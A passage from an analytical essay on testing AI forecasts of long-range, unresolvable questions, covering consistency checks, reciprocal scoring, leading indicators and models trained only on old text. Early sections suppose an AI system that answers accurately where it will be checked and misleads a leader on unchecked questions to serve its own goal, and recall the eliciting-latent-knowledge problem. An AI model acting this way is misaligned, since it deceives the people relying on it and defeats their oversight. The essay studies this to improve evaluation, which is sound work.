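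She hopes for a policy of estimating every event's true probability as well as the evidence allows, whether or not anyone will check.

A model can also reproduce the consensus or predict that things will stay as they are, which works nearly as well on many benchmark questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a rule that uses no language model. It gives the market price where there is one and otherwise the past frequency for that kind of question. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, the entries from Cassi, xAI and a third developer were not significantly more accurate than this rule. Murphy's own system was significantly more accurate, though he tested it on events that had already happened. The xAI entry also clearly beat the rule on dataset questions. Even so, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) is right that a low Brier score alone doesn't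 show how much a model has learned about an individual question.

With enough resolved questions, we can detect that a system is repeating the consensus wherever the consensus is wrong. If the true probability is 50% on every question and the consensus is 53%, it takes about 4,400 independent questions before the expected difference in score reaches two standard errors. Where the consensus is right, no number of resolved questions will expose the habit. On the treaty, the system may just repeat what most commentators think.

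Training can encourage this policy. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a model trained only on market prices will have difficulty outperforming the market. Training on outcomes avoids that limit, but a single outcome is a noisy training signal because a lucky guess earns as much reward as a well-reasoned one.

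They also suggest a way to train on questions that never clearly resolve, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. The developer would reward the model for predicting the answer a model will give later, when more information is available. That would bring training closer to the leader's questions. But if the later answer repeats a popular opinion, the training will reward the model for predicting that opinion, even if it is false.

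The remaining possibility is a selective policy, which estimates the truth where answers get checked and gives other answers elsewhere. The average Brier score includes only resolved questions, so a selective forecaster could change its answer about 2050 from 5% to 95% without affecting its score. Another million resolved questions wouldn't distinguish the selective policy from the truthful one, because both give the same answer to all of them.

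A selective policy can result from poor generalisation, without any intention to deceive. For example, a model trained on three-month questions might not allow enough for the extra time when a deadline is 25 years away, and so give too low a probability. Three-month questions wouldn't expose this mistake, which many people made in Tetlock's 25-year study.

A developer's influence could have the same effect. An AI company has a commercial interest in whether governments restrict AI. If it trained its model to sound reassuring about AI, perhaps only to avoid alarming customers, the model's long-range estimates of AI risk could become too low. The company would have less reason to distort forecasts of next month's elections, and doing so would make those forecasts less accurate.

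Training could also have given the system a goal of its own that depends on the leader's decision. It could then serve that goal by being accurate on questions that build its reputation and misleading her on the treaty. It would have to recognise which questions somebody will check, but that is often easy because a tournament question, for example, has a deadline and a named source that will settle it.

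Poor generalisation is the most likely of these causes because it requires no motive or plan. The others could do more damage, because errors that serve somebody's interests would all push the leader in the same direction.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI trustworthy, described a general version of this problem in its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with a camera so that it still shows the diamond. To predict the false picture correctly, the system may need an internal representation of the theft.

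The developers want the system to report whether the diamond is really there. They can train it on cases where they know the answer, but it might learn either to report what it has represented internally or to predict what a person watching the screen would believe. These give different answers only when the person is fooled, and the developers can't train on those cases because they don't know the correct answers. The report describes how each of a series of training methods could fail.

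The leader is in a similar position. She can check the system's answers about elections, but not whether a treaty would have prevented a catastrophe. However, the comparison assumes that the system has information she lacks. If its best estimate for 2050 is no better than a commentator's, it has no such information, and honesty alone wouldn't make the forecast useful.

Models sometimes have relevant knowledge that does not improve their forecasts. In numerical forecasting tests by Merrill and colleagues, models correctly identified periods of hyperinflation in 46 of 48 direct questions but forecast them poorly. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them. It then followed the existing trend and gave central estimates about seven million times too high. The model did not conceal the relevant knowledge, but the leader would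 still have received the wrong number.

### Does general ability carry over?

Outcome scores can't distinguish these policies, but training may be more likely to produce some of them than others. A model trained on elections, wars, court cases and football may learn one general way of weighing evidence more easily than a separate trick for each subject. A general method could also work on questions unlike any in the model's training.

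Models that are better at other tasks are also better forecasters, as we would expect if forecasting depends on general reasoning. Karger and colleagues found that forecasting accuracy rose with the computing power used to train a model and with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Lee and colleagues, who built the Freeciv benchmark, report a correlation of 0.68 across 23 models between accuracy on ForecastBench and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests.

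The same index predicts accuracy in the game. Across 31 models, the correlation was 0.63 for forecasts of turn 90, 0.29 for turn 210 and 0.56 for turn 270, the furthest horizon. With so few models, the lower figure for turn 210 may be chance. General ability helps models forecast both real events and an invented world whose future they could not have read about. This is better evidence of transfer than improvement on another batch of news questions would be.

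The models in this comparison range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. A leader would choose among the best few, whose abilities differ much less and are a weaker guide to which will forecast better.

In tests by Merrill and colleagues, more capable models also made worse long-range forecasts of amounts. In the game, the correlation between capability and accuracy fell from 0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest. The researchers used artificial data to find the cause. More capable models did worse when growth kept accelerating and then reversed (a correlation of −0.62), but better when growth was steady before a similar fall (0.61). In one family of models, both greater size and the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant increased the errors. Computing power, investment and other quantities that matter for AI have grown at accelerating rates, and a leader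 particularly needs to know when such growth might stop.

The case for general ability also mainly addresses the worry about poor generalisation. It does much less to rule out a developer's influence or the system having its own aims. A more capable model is likely both to make better estimates about 2050 and to be better at detecting that nobody will check them in time.

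## How can a forecast be tested before its question resolves?

A machine forecaster can give careless or slanted answers about 2050 because nobody will know the outcome in time to catch them. Before then, a leader can compare a forecast with the system's other answers or with other skilled forecasters' predictions, and watch for events that should come first if the forecast is right. Researchers can also try the same forecasting method on past decades, whose outcomes they already know.

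### Consistency checks

Probabilities have to obey certain rules, whatever happens in the world. Two of them are

P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If a system gives a 20% chance to widespread alarm about AI by 2036, and a 50% chance to a treaty by then if there is alarm, it must give a 10% chance to both happening. The overall chance of a treaty can't be lower than that, so if the system puts it at 4%, at least one of its answers is wrong, and the leader can see this today.

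A system that breaks these rules would lose money by betting on its own forecasts. Suppose it gives 60% to a treaty and 60% to no treaty. At those probabilities, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a treaty, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if there isn't. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 either way.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. They imagine an automated market that opens at the system's probabilities. A trader who moves a price from f to p earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it doesn't. If the system says f for an event and g for its opposite, the trader moves the two prices to a consistent pair, p and 1 − p, and picks p so that the profit is the same whatever happens. That profit is

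−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

It is zero when f and g add up to 1. When f is 50% and g is 60%, it is about 0.01, and the researchers count any value of 0.01 or more as a failed check.

The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points off 100%, but the profit is 0.057. Even so, the threshold is too lenient for rare disasters. A system that gives 2% to a disaster and 99.8% to no disaster narrowly passes, with a profit of 0.0095, although its second answer implies a 0.2% chance of disaster. If a precaution is worth buying whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%, a leader would buy it based on the first answer but not the second.

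### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed tests like these in 2023. Paleka and colleagues write that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 failed even simple ones, such as checking that the probabilities a model gives an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

The 2024 study compared consistency with accuracy in versions of eight language models. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles, and all resolved between May and August 2024. The models answered each question in a related group separately. For six of the ten rules, the table gives the correlation between a forecaster's violations and its Brier score. A high positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The last column, calculated from the rules themselves, shows whether someone who always answers 50% would pass.

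| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
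| P(A) is the weighted average of its values with and without B | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The rule for conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy. It is also one of only three rules broken by a forecaster that answers 50% to every question, because the probability of both events should then be 50% of 50%, or 25%. The most obvious check, which compares the forecasts for an event and its opposite, was a poor guide. On the news questions, forecasters that broke that rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

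These correlations come from a small set of forecasters, and because ten rules were tested, the highest figure is probably partly due to luck. Stronger models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Their error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not much lower than the figures for the ten rules combined. (A second measure of inconsistency, based on how much random variation a sensible forecaster would show, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.) A leader who already knows which model is generally stronger may therefore learn only a little more from its overall consistency.

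All of these questions resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once these resolve, researchers can test whether consistency also correlates with accuracy over several years.

### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

If consistency and accuracy are correlated, making a system more consistent might make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a small OpenAI model. For each question, they generated a related one, then replaced the model's forecast with the one the imaginary trader would have chosen. The forecasts became more consistent on the rule used for the correction, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

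*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why such repairs can fail. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Anyone who wins by five has also won by one, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The smallest repair sets both to 45%. If the true figures are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the repair makes the first forecast worse, because it was already exactly right.

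In that second case, the total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, because one forecast improves by more than the other worsens. Any smallest repair of this kind reduces the total error, since the true probabilities are consistent. But the leader may care only about the forecast that got worse.

In their own method, a second language model reads the written reasoning behind each related forecast and then revises the forecasts. They trained this model to jointly reduce its squared error on resolved questions, its inconsistency, and its distance from the original forecasts. They then tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026.

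The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1 with a search tool and were inconsistent. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to a total about 22 percentage points away from 100%. When a list of alternatives covered every possible outcome, the total typically differed from 100% by about 47 points. The revisions cut the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

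The training also rewarded accuracy, so consistency alone can't explain the better score. Removing the written reasoning shrank the improvement in the Brier score to 2.7%. A language model with no special training for the task produced perfectly consistent forecasts, but they were 4% less accurate than the original ones.

A set of forecasts can be perfectly consistent and wrong throughout. Suppose one system assigns a 10% chance to alarm, a 10% chance to a treaty if there is alarm, and no chance to a treaty otherwise. It then gives 1% to a treaty, 99% to no treaty, and 9% to alarm without a treaty, which are all consistent. A second system also rules out a treaty without alarm, but puts the chance of alarm at 20% and the chance of a treaty after alarm at 50%. It gives 10% to a treaty, and its forecasts pass every consistency check too. Any complete picture of the future produces consistent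 probabilities, including one that a developer has slanted.

Consistency limits some kinds of slanting. A treaty signed by 2030 is also a treaty signed by 2050, so a system that gives the first a 5% chance must give the second at least 5%. If the prospect of a bad score keeps its forecasts for 2030 honest, the system can't dismiss the treaty altogether in its forecasts for 2050, though it could still give a probability of 6% or 90%.

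### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring checks a forecaster's answers against other people's answers, rather than against each other as consistency checks do. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a version in which organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other team's forecasts. A team that forecasts the risk of an engineered pandemic over 25 years can therefore get its score within days.

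Suppose a forecaster's penalty is (f − m)², where f is her forecast and m is the other team's median. If both teams have the same information and are trying to answer correctly, her best guess at m is her own best estimate of the risk. No forecaster can then gain by changing only her own answer, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

There are other equilibria, however. If everyone on the other team answers 50% to save effort, a forecaster does best by answering 50% as well. Karger and colleagues accept that the method works only if the organisers' rules make collusion and low-effort guessing impractical or unattractive. Keeping the teams apart helps when the forecasters are people, but it may not help when they are language models, because two copies of the same model can arrive at the same low-effort answer without any contact.

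The evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from questions that resolve. Karger and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which reciprocal scores and ordinary accuracy scores were highly correlated, "at least in the short run". We would expect this wherever the median forecast of a skilled group is usually close to the truth, because predicting the median is then almost the same task as predicting the event.

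Predicting the group's forecast and predicting the outcome become different tasks when the whole group is wrong. For example, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the mathematics olympiad, which it later did. A forecaster asked to match that figure would have had a reciprocal penalty of zero by saying 2.3%, but a Brier penalty of 0.95. Someone who said 50% would have had a reciprocal penalty of 0.23 and a Brier penalty of 0.25.

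The method also discourages people from using what only they know. After talking to the negotiators, a forecaster might put the chance of a treaty at 10% but expect the other team to say 2%. Her expected penalty is at least 0.0064 if she reports 10%, but could be zero if she reports 2%. A forecaster with a better theory of AI progress than her colleagues is in the same position.

Shared error is a particular danger when machine forecasters are similar. The two systems that put the chance of a treaty at 1% and 2.2% would have received a nearly perfect reciprocal penalty of 0.00014, even if both estimates were off by a factor of ten.

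Karger and colleagues recognize that opinions are a poor substitute for outcomes. They call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias in forecasts or help predict events that do resolve. They propose asking for a reciprocal forecast alongside every long-range question. The method can also cover questions that can never resolve, such as which of several policies is the most promising, which is the half of the leader's treaty question that ordinary scoring cannot assess. It gives forecasters a reason to work hard on such questions, but their scores measure how well they know each other's views.

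### Earlier questions that resolve

A leader can also look for earlier events that would make the distant outcome more or less likely. Suppose she puts the chance of a treaty by 2036 at 2%. The indicator is whether Washington and Beijing start formal talks on inspecting each other's data centres by the end of 2028. She thinks this has a probability of 0.6 if a treaty is coming and 0.1 if it isn't. If the talks start, the chance of a treaty becomes

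(0.02 × 0.6)/(0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.012/0.110 = 10.9%

If they don't start, it falls to 0.9%. She would learn a good deal by 2028, eight years before the deadline.

The result depends heavily on the two probabilities she chose, and nobody has tested either. They describe how often talks come before a kind of treaty that has never existed. If governments often start talks for show, the second probability should be higher.

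| Chance of talks if a treaty is coming | Chance of talks if it isn't | Chance of a treaty once talks start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2% |

Scoring forecasts of the indicator doesn't solve this, because a forecaster can predict indicators perfectly and still be badly wrong about what they indicate. Her figures imply an 11% chance that talks will start. Suppose a rival gives the treaty a 20% chance, and gives the talks a 15% chance if the treaty is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. He also gets 11% for the talks (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.11), so the two will get the same Brier score whether or not talks start. Yet if they do start, she will put the chance of a treaty at 10.9% and he will put it at 27%.

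Using several indicators helps if they provide separate evidence. If a second event has the same two probabilities as the talks and is independent of them whether or not a treaty follows, seeing both raises the chance of a treaty to 42%. If the second event merely follows from the first, the chance stays at 10.9%, and an adviser who counts it as separate evidence will be far too confident.

Karger and colleagues recommend choosing clusters of short-range questions that bear on a long-range outcome, such as AI disrupting white-collar work on a large scale by about 2040. In 2015 experts nominated three early warning signs for that scenario, aiming for signs that correlated strongly with the outcome but little with each other. The simplest clusters rely on informed people's hunches about those correlations, so their quality depends on how accurate the hunches are.

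The Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional trees to study AI risk. A conditional tree puts the indicators in chronological order. Forecasters estimate the chance of the first event, then the chance of the second depending on whether the first happened, and so on up to the outcome. The institute's 75 questions about AI risk came from this work. Only the forecasters' own judgments support the branches in these trees.

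Only a few of the tree's branches can be checked against what happens. Suppose that if talks start, a trial inspection has a 25% chance of taking place by 2031, and that a treaty has a 36% chance after a trial and a 2.5% chance without one. These figures agree with the 10.9% above. The 36% is the most useful number in the tree because it shows what a trial inspection could achieve. But nobody can score it unless both talks and a trial take place, and the chance of that is 11% × 25%, or about 3%.

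### Grading a scenario as it unfolds

Some forecasters write a dated story instead of a tree, which lets readers check the early chapters before the later ones. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote the best-known example, *AI 2027* (2025), one period at a time, beginning with mid-2025. They state that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and not a recommendation.

It is hard to tell what an early mistake, such as the scenario's overestimate of the speed-up from AI tools, implies about the rest of the forecast. A scenario describes one of many possible futures, so even an excellent forecaster should expect to get some details wrong. The authors also explain that, when they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Its absence in 2027 alone would therefore not refute them.

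The scenario also has two endings, one in which AI development slows down and one in which the race continues. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the second from roughly the same starting points as the first. Even if the shared early chapters proved accurate, a leader would therefore still not know which ending to expect, which is the question she most needs help with.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is an older scenario covering the years up to 2026, so more of its forecasts can now be checked. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, compared them with events by subject and found that the technical forecasts were mostly correct. As predicted, language models became chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents. The scenario was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of the political, geopolitical and cultural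 forecasts were wrong.

This is only one scenario, and Nardo chose it to support an argument. Still, the split matters for anyone who uses technical milestones as indicators. A forecaster can gain trust by extending trends in computing power and benchmark scores, and that trust can carry over to predictions about governments, where those trends are of little use. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, so the record is strongest on technical subjects, which will matter less.

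### Forecasting from old text

Unlike these tests, replaying history compares a long-range forecast with its outcome. Astral Codex Ten describes the "dream experimental setup" as removing everything a machine forecaster knows about modern events and then asking it to forecast them. Tetlock's 25-year study made a similar comparison for human forecasters by waiting for the events to happen. A machine given only the information available in 1930 could in principle forecast 1950 and be scored the same day.

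Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, though it would be the easiest way to run the test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports an earlier finding that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially if it is connected to the question only through a chain of causes. For example, a model told to answer as if it were 2019 might not mention the pandemic when asked about airlines in 2020, but it could still lower its forecast of their profits.

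*Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) tests for this problem using events that nobody could have predicted from the information the models were given. It reports evidence of the problem when models predicted companies' risks from their earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies. In one test, a model mentioned Covid-19 in 6.8% of its answers about the risks of 2020, although it was given calls from 2019, before the term existed.

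A model that can only look up pages from before an event may still have learned the outcome in training. In November 2026, three co-founders of xAI launched Epochal, whose first product lets AI agents browse the web as it was on a chosen date (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). The archive holds more than a trillion pages from 30 years, according to 24.kg's *Новая компания Epochal научит искусственный интеллект предсказывать будущее*. Models can also recognise that they are being tested on the past, so Epochal matches the archive's date to the period of the model's training.

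That makes the test fairer, but it limits the horizon to the time since the model's training ended, which is a year or two at most for current systems. Kommersant's *Машину времени собрали на ИИ* noted that the company had not reported any accuracy figures at its launch.

Testing forecasts over decades requires a model whose training data doesn't cover those decades. Several groups have trained such models from scratch. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces a set of them for Polish and lists others. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small models with cut-off years between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Someone could ask the 1999 version for a 25-year forecast and score it today. Other models have much earlier cut-offs. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

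| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest date of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | Before 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |

Talkie, released on 27 April 2026, was the largest model of its kind at the time, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026). *Introducing talkie* reports an early result that bears on forecasting. Talkie's developers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and measured the model's surprise at each one, using its logarithmic score on the text in bits. Each additional bit means the model assigned the text half the probability. Events after 1930 were more surprising than earlier ones, and the rise was particularly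 pronounced for the 1950s.

This shows that the model has less information about the period after its cut-off, as it should, but not how well it forecasts. The model could give a description of a television broadcast a low probability because of the vocabulary, even if it gave the event a fairly high one. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to collect probabilities for definite questions and score them. As of early December 2026, none of these projects appears to have published such scores for forecasts decades ahead.

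*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents chat models trained only on text from before a set date, and describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound. A larger model with the same cut-off might do better. The same caution applies to any failure by talkie, a small model trained on far less text than a modern system. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about forecasting with older models, which lack the abilities of the latest ones.

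talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes a partial remedy, a twin model with the same design, trained with the same amount of computing power but on modern text. If the twin reasons much better than talkie on tasks that need no knowledge of recent events, talkie's poor forecasts may be due to the text it was trained on rather than the difficulty of forecasting 20 years ahead.

### Leaks from the future

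A model trained on old text can pass the test because it has already seen some of the answers. Document dates are unreliable, so later text can get into the training data. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Library catalogues also contain wrong dates, and editors add footnotes long after publication.

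*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a 1930 cut-off that produced information about a president in 1936. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes outputs "Digitized by Google". The second leak is harmless, but it shows that modern material got past the filters.

Even the software that turns scanned pages into text can introduce modern facts. *Time Machine Experiments* explains that talkie's developers avoided the latest AI systems because they sometimes fill gaps in an old page with modern information. The older software makes more mistakes. In controlled experiments that The Decoder describes, models trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Developers therefore have to choose between a weaker model and a greater risk of leaks.

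Knowledge of later events could also have leaked into the chat version of talkie because its developers used a language model to judge its answers during training. If that judge is a modern system, it could rate answers higher when they fit what later happened, even if the training text included no modern documents.

*Vintage Large Language Models* concludes that some leakage of later information is unavoidable. Later generations decided which books to keep, reprint and scan, and they probably kept more of the writers who turned out to be right. A model trained on the surviving books may therefore appear to forecast better than any reader of the time could have.

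The questions can leak information about the outcome too, because the people who write them know what happened. Nobody in 1930 was asking whether a single bomb would destroy a city within 20 years, so including that question in a test hints that one did. Researchers could avoid this by using only questions that people asked at the time, but that would leave out most of the events that nobody foresaw.

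### How few histories there are

A researcher could write 10,000 questions about the world between 1930 and 1955, but the Depression, the Second World War and the atomic bomb would each determine many of the answers. If any two outcomes from such a period have a correlation of 0.1, the questions together provide no more information than ten independent ones, however many she adds.

The years from 1913 to today contain only four separate 25-year periods, which would provide about as much evidence as 40 independent questions. That is roughly enough to detect a forecaster who says 70% when the true probability is 40%, but detecting a disaster forecast that is ten times too low would take about 970 questions. Starting in 1800 would give nine periods, but there would be less text for the earliest models, and the world then was less like ours. Games such as Freeciv can generate as many histories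 as needed, but these are histories of the game rather than of the real world.

Developers would also be tempted to reuse the same history. If they try 50 versions of a forecasting system on the twentieth century and keep the best, its score will partly reflect how well they have fitted it to that century. They could guard against this by choosing a version on one period and testing it only once on another, but that would use up one of the few periods available.

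Old text can supply questions that were unprecedented at the time and now have answers, which current tournaments lack. Some are close to the leader's own questions. In April 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan signed a treaty in London that limited their warships. A model with talkie's cut-off could estimate the chance that all three would still accept such limits in 1940. Japan had abandoned the limits by 1936, so a forecast of 20% would score better than one of 80%. But this is only one treaty, and a single later footnote left in the training text by mistake could have given the model the answer.

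## How much weight should a leader give a probability that cannot be checked?

The leader has to decide what to do about the treaty long before anyone can score the forecast. She can ignore the machine's probability, adopt it, or adjust her own estimate partway toward it. How much weight she should give it depends on what the machine's record supports. People who design exams face a similar problem, because schools and licensing boards use scores to make decisions about much more than the questions on the exam.

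### From a score to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that only a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores can be valid, although people often call the test itself valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. An evaluator should write out every claim that leads from the score to the use, then check the evidence for each one. More ambitious claims need more support.

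Suppose a learner driver gets 90% on a written test. An examiner who concludes that she knows the rules of the road must assume that she would have done about as well on other questions. If he concludes that she will drive safely, he must also assume that people who know the rules follow them in traffic. A longer written test would help him check the first assumption but not the second.

More claims separate a machine forecaster's Brier score from trust in its strategic advice.

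| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The score reflects the system's own forecasting | It copied market prices or found leaked answers |
| It would do as well on new questions of the same kind | It was lucky |
| Its accuracy holds over decades and for unprecedented events | It relies on base rates that don't exist there |
| It forecasts equally well when nobody will check | Training rewarded only the answers that developers could score |
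| It can also predict the effects of actions | It confuses causes with correlations |
| A leader who uses its advice will make better decisions | She asks the wrong question or misreads the answer |

Another thousand resolved tournament questions would strengthen the first two claims but do little for the rest. And if the leader gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones above it are, the chance that all six are true is only 53%.

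In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that Kane's approach combines two questions that need different methods: what a score means and whether people should use it. For example, if officials stopped gathering their own intelligence because machine forecasts are so cheap, that would be a reason to restrict the forecasts, but it wouldn't make them any less accurate. On either Cizek's view or Kane's, the leader can accept that a machine is excellent at short-range forecasting and still not base a treaty decision on it.

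### What a good score does to belief in transfer

Suppose the leader considers three possibilities. The machine may have general skill, which applies to the treaty as well as to next month's elections. It may have narrow skill, which applies only to questions like those in tournaments. Or it may have no real skill. Before seeing any results, she assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

She then learns that the machine has matched the superforecasters on a benchmark. She thinks a system with general skill would pass this test 95% of the time, one with narrow skill 80% of the time, and one with no skill 5% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of passing, then divides by the total, which is

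0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.455

| | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Narrow skill | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| No skill | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probability of general skill has more than doubled, but only because the test has nearly ruled out incompetence. The test raised the odds of general against narrow skill only slightly, from 2:3 to about 2.4:3, because a system with narrow skill is almost as likely to pass as one with general skill.

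Each further test of the same kind would help only a little. Four passes would bring the odds to about 4 to 3 if each gave independent evidence. In practice they would shift the odds less, because a system with narrow skill that has passed one such test will probably pass the next.

A test that a machine with only narrow skill would usually fail would be much more informative. Suppose that, after the benchmark, the machine has to forecast events decades ahead using only old text. The leader thinks the machine has a 60% chance of passing if its skill is general, 10% if its skill is narrow and 5% if it has none. A pass would raise the leader's probability of general skill from 0.42 to 0.82, and a failure would lower it to 0.24.

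All these results depend on her starting probabilities. If she had given general skill a probability of 0.05 and narrow skill 0.45, the benchmark result would have raised the probability of general skill only to 0.11. The link between models' general ability and their forecasts in an invented game is a reason to start higher, and their poor results on conditional questions are a reason to start lower. Neither determines a precise starting probability, so two sensible leaders could read the same leaderboard and end up at 0.11 and 0.42.

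### When the doubt matters

Suppose the machine gives the treaty a 2% chance, while the leader's diplomats and other sources put it at 15%. She is considering spending $50 million on equipment for inspecting foreign data centres. The equipment would be worth $1 billion if there is a treaty and nothing otherwise, so buying it pays if the chance of a treaty is above 5%.

If she gives the machine a weight of w and her other sources the rest, her combined estimate is

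2% × w + 15% × (1 − w)

This falls below 5% only if w is above 10/13, or about 0.77. She should therefore buy the equipment unless she gives the machine more than about 3.3 times as much weight as all her other sources combined.

The leader could set the weight equal to the probability that the machine has general skill. That makes sense if she would accept 2% from a machine with general skill and would otherwise rely on the 15%. A weight of 0.42 gives a combined estimate of 9.5%, so she buys the equipment. If the machine had also passed the harder test, the weight would be 0.82 and the combined estimate about 4.3%, so she wouldn't buy it.

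The weight a leader gives the machine's probability often makes no difference to her decision. If the machine's estimate were 8%, both it and the estimate from her other sources would be above her threshold for buying the equipment, so she should buy it whatever weight she gave the machine. If her other sources' estimate were 4%, both would be below the threshold, and she shouldn't buy it. She needs to settle how much she trusts the machine only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

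This model is very simple. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would lower the critical weight from 0.77 to 0.56, so the choice of formula could change her decision. The calculation also uses the diplomats' 15% without adjusting it for their accuracy, although nobody may ever have scored their forecasts. If they had read the machine's forecast before giving their own, she would be counting the machine's forecast twice.

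A weighted average also ignores the reasons behind the numbers. If the machine's 2% is based on a new Chinese law that the diplomats missed, they might lower their estimate once they heard about it. If the 2% doesn't account for talks already under way, she could discount it. She may also have more than two choices. For example, she could spend $5 million on a prototype now and decide about the rest next year.

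### Are the alternatives better tested?

The best argument for using the machine's forecast is that a minister or diplomat would struggle just as much to support every claim that links their track record to their advice. Gilbert (2026) recalls in *How AI can transform policymaking* that, during her time in the British government, four men from the same school more than once made policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer.

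She also describes a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service, which the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry paid 21 private companies partly by results, although reoffending data took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but reoffenders committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. She wants governments to use more AI and chose these examples herself, but they show that a large public decision can rest on a forecast nobody had tested.

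Asking a human superforecaster instead of a machine may change little. When Astral Codex Ten asked about halving the rate of colds by 2040, the two machine forecasters gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. That is one question, and all three forecasts could be wrong, but the human forecast would not have led to a different decision.

However, the lack of evidence for other advisers isn't evidence for the machine. Writing for Good Judgment, Hatch says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that nobody has directly compared superforecasters and machines on hard cases such as geopolitics and strategic risk. People may also trust a machine's number too readily. Astral Codex Ten expects them to accept a forecast of 11% from an AI that they would dismiss as falsely precise from a person. A precise figure could persuade a minister to drop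 a fallback plan that she might have kept if she knew she was acting on a hunch.

A leader can guard against this by limiting the machine's weight and recording its forecasts alongside her advisers'. Ignoring the machine would also be a judgment about its weight, with no better evidence behind it. So the argument justifies consulting the machine, but comes nowhere near justifying a weight of 0.77 on the treaty.

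### Experts and explicit models

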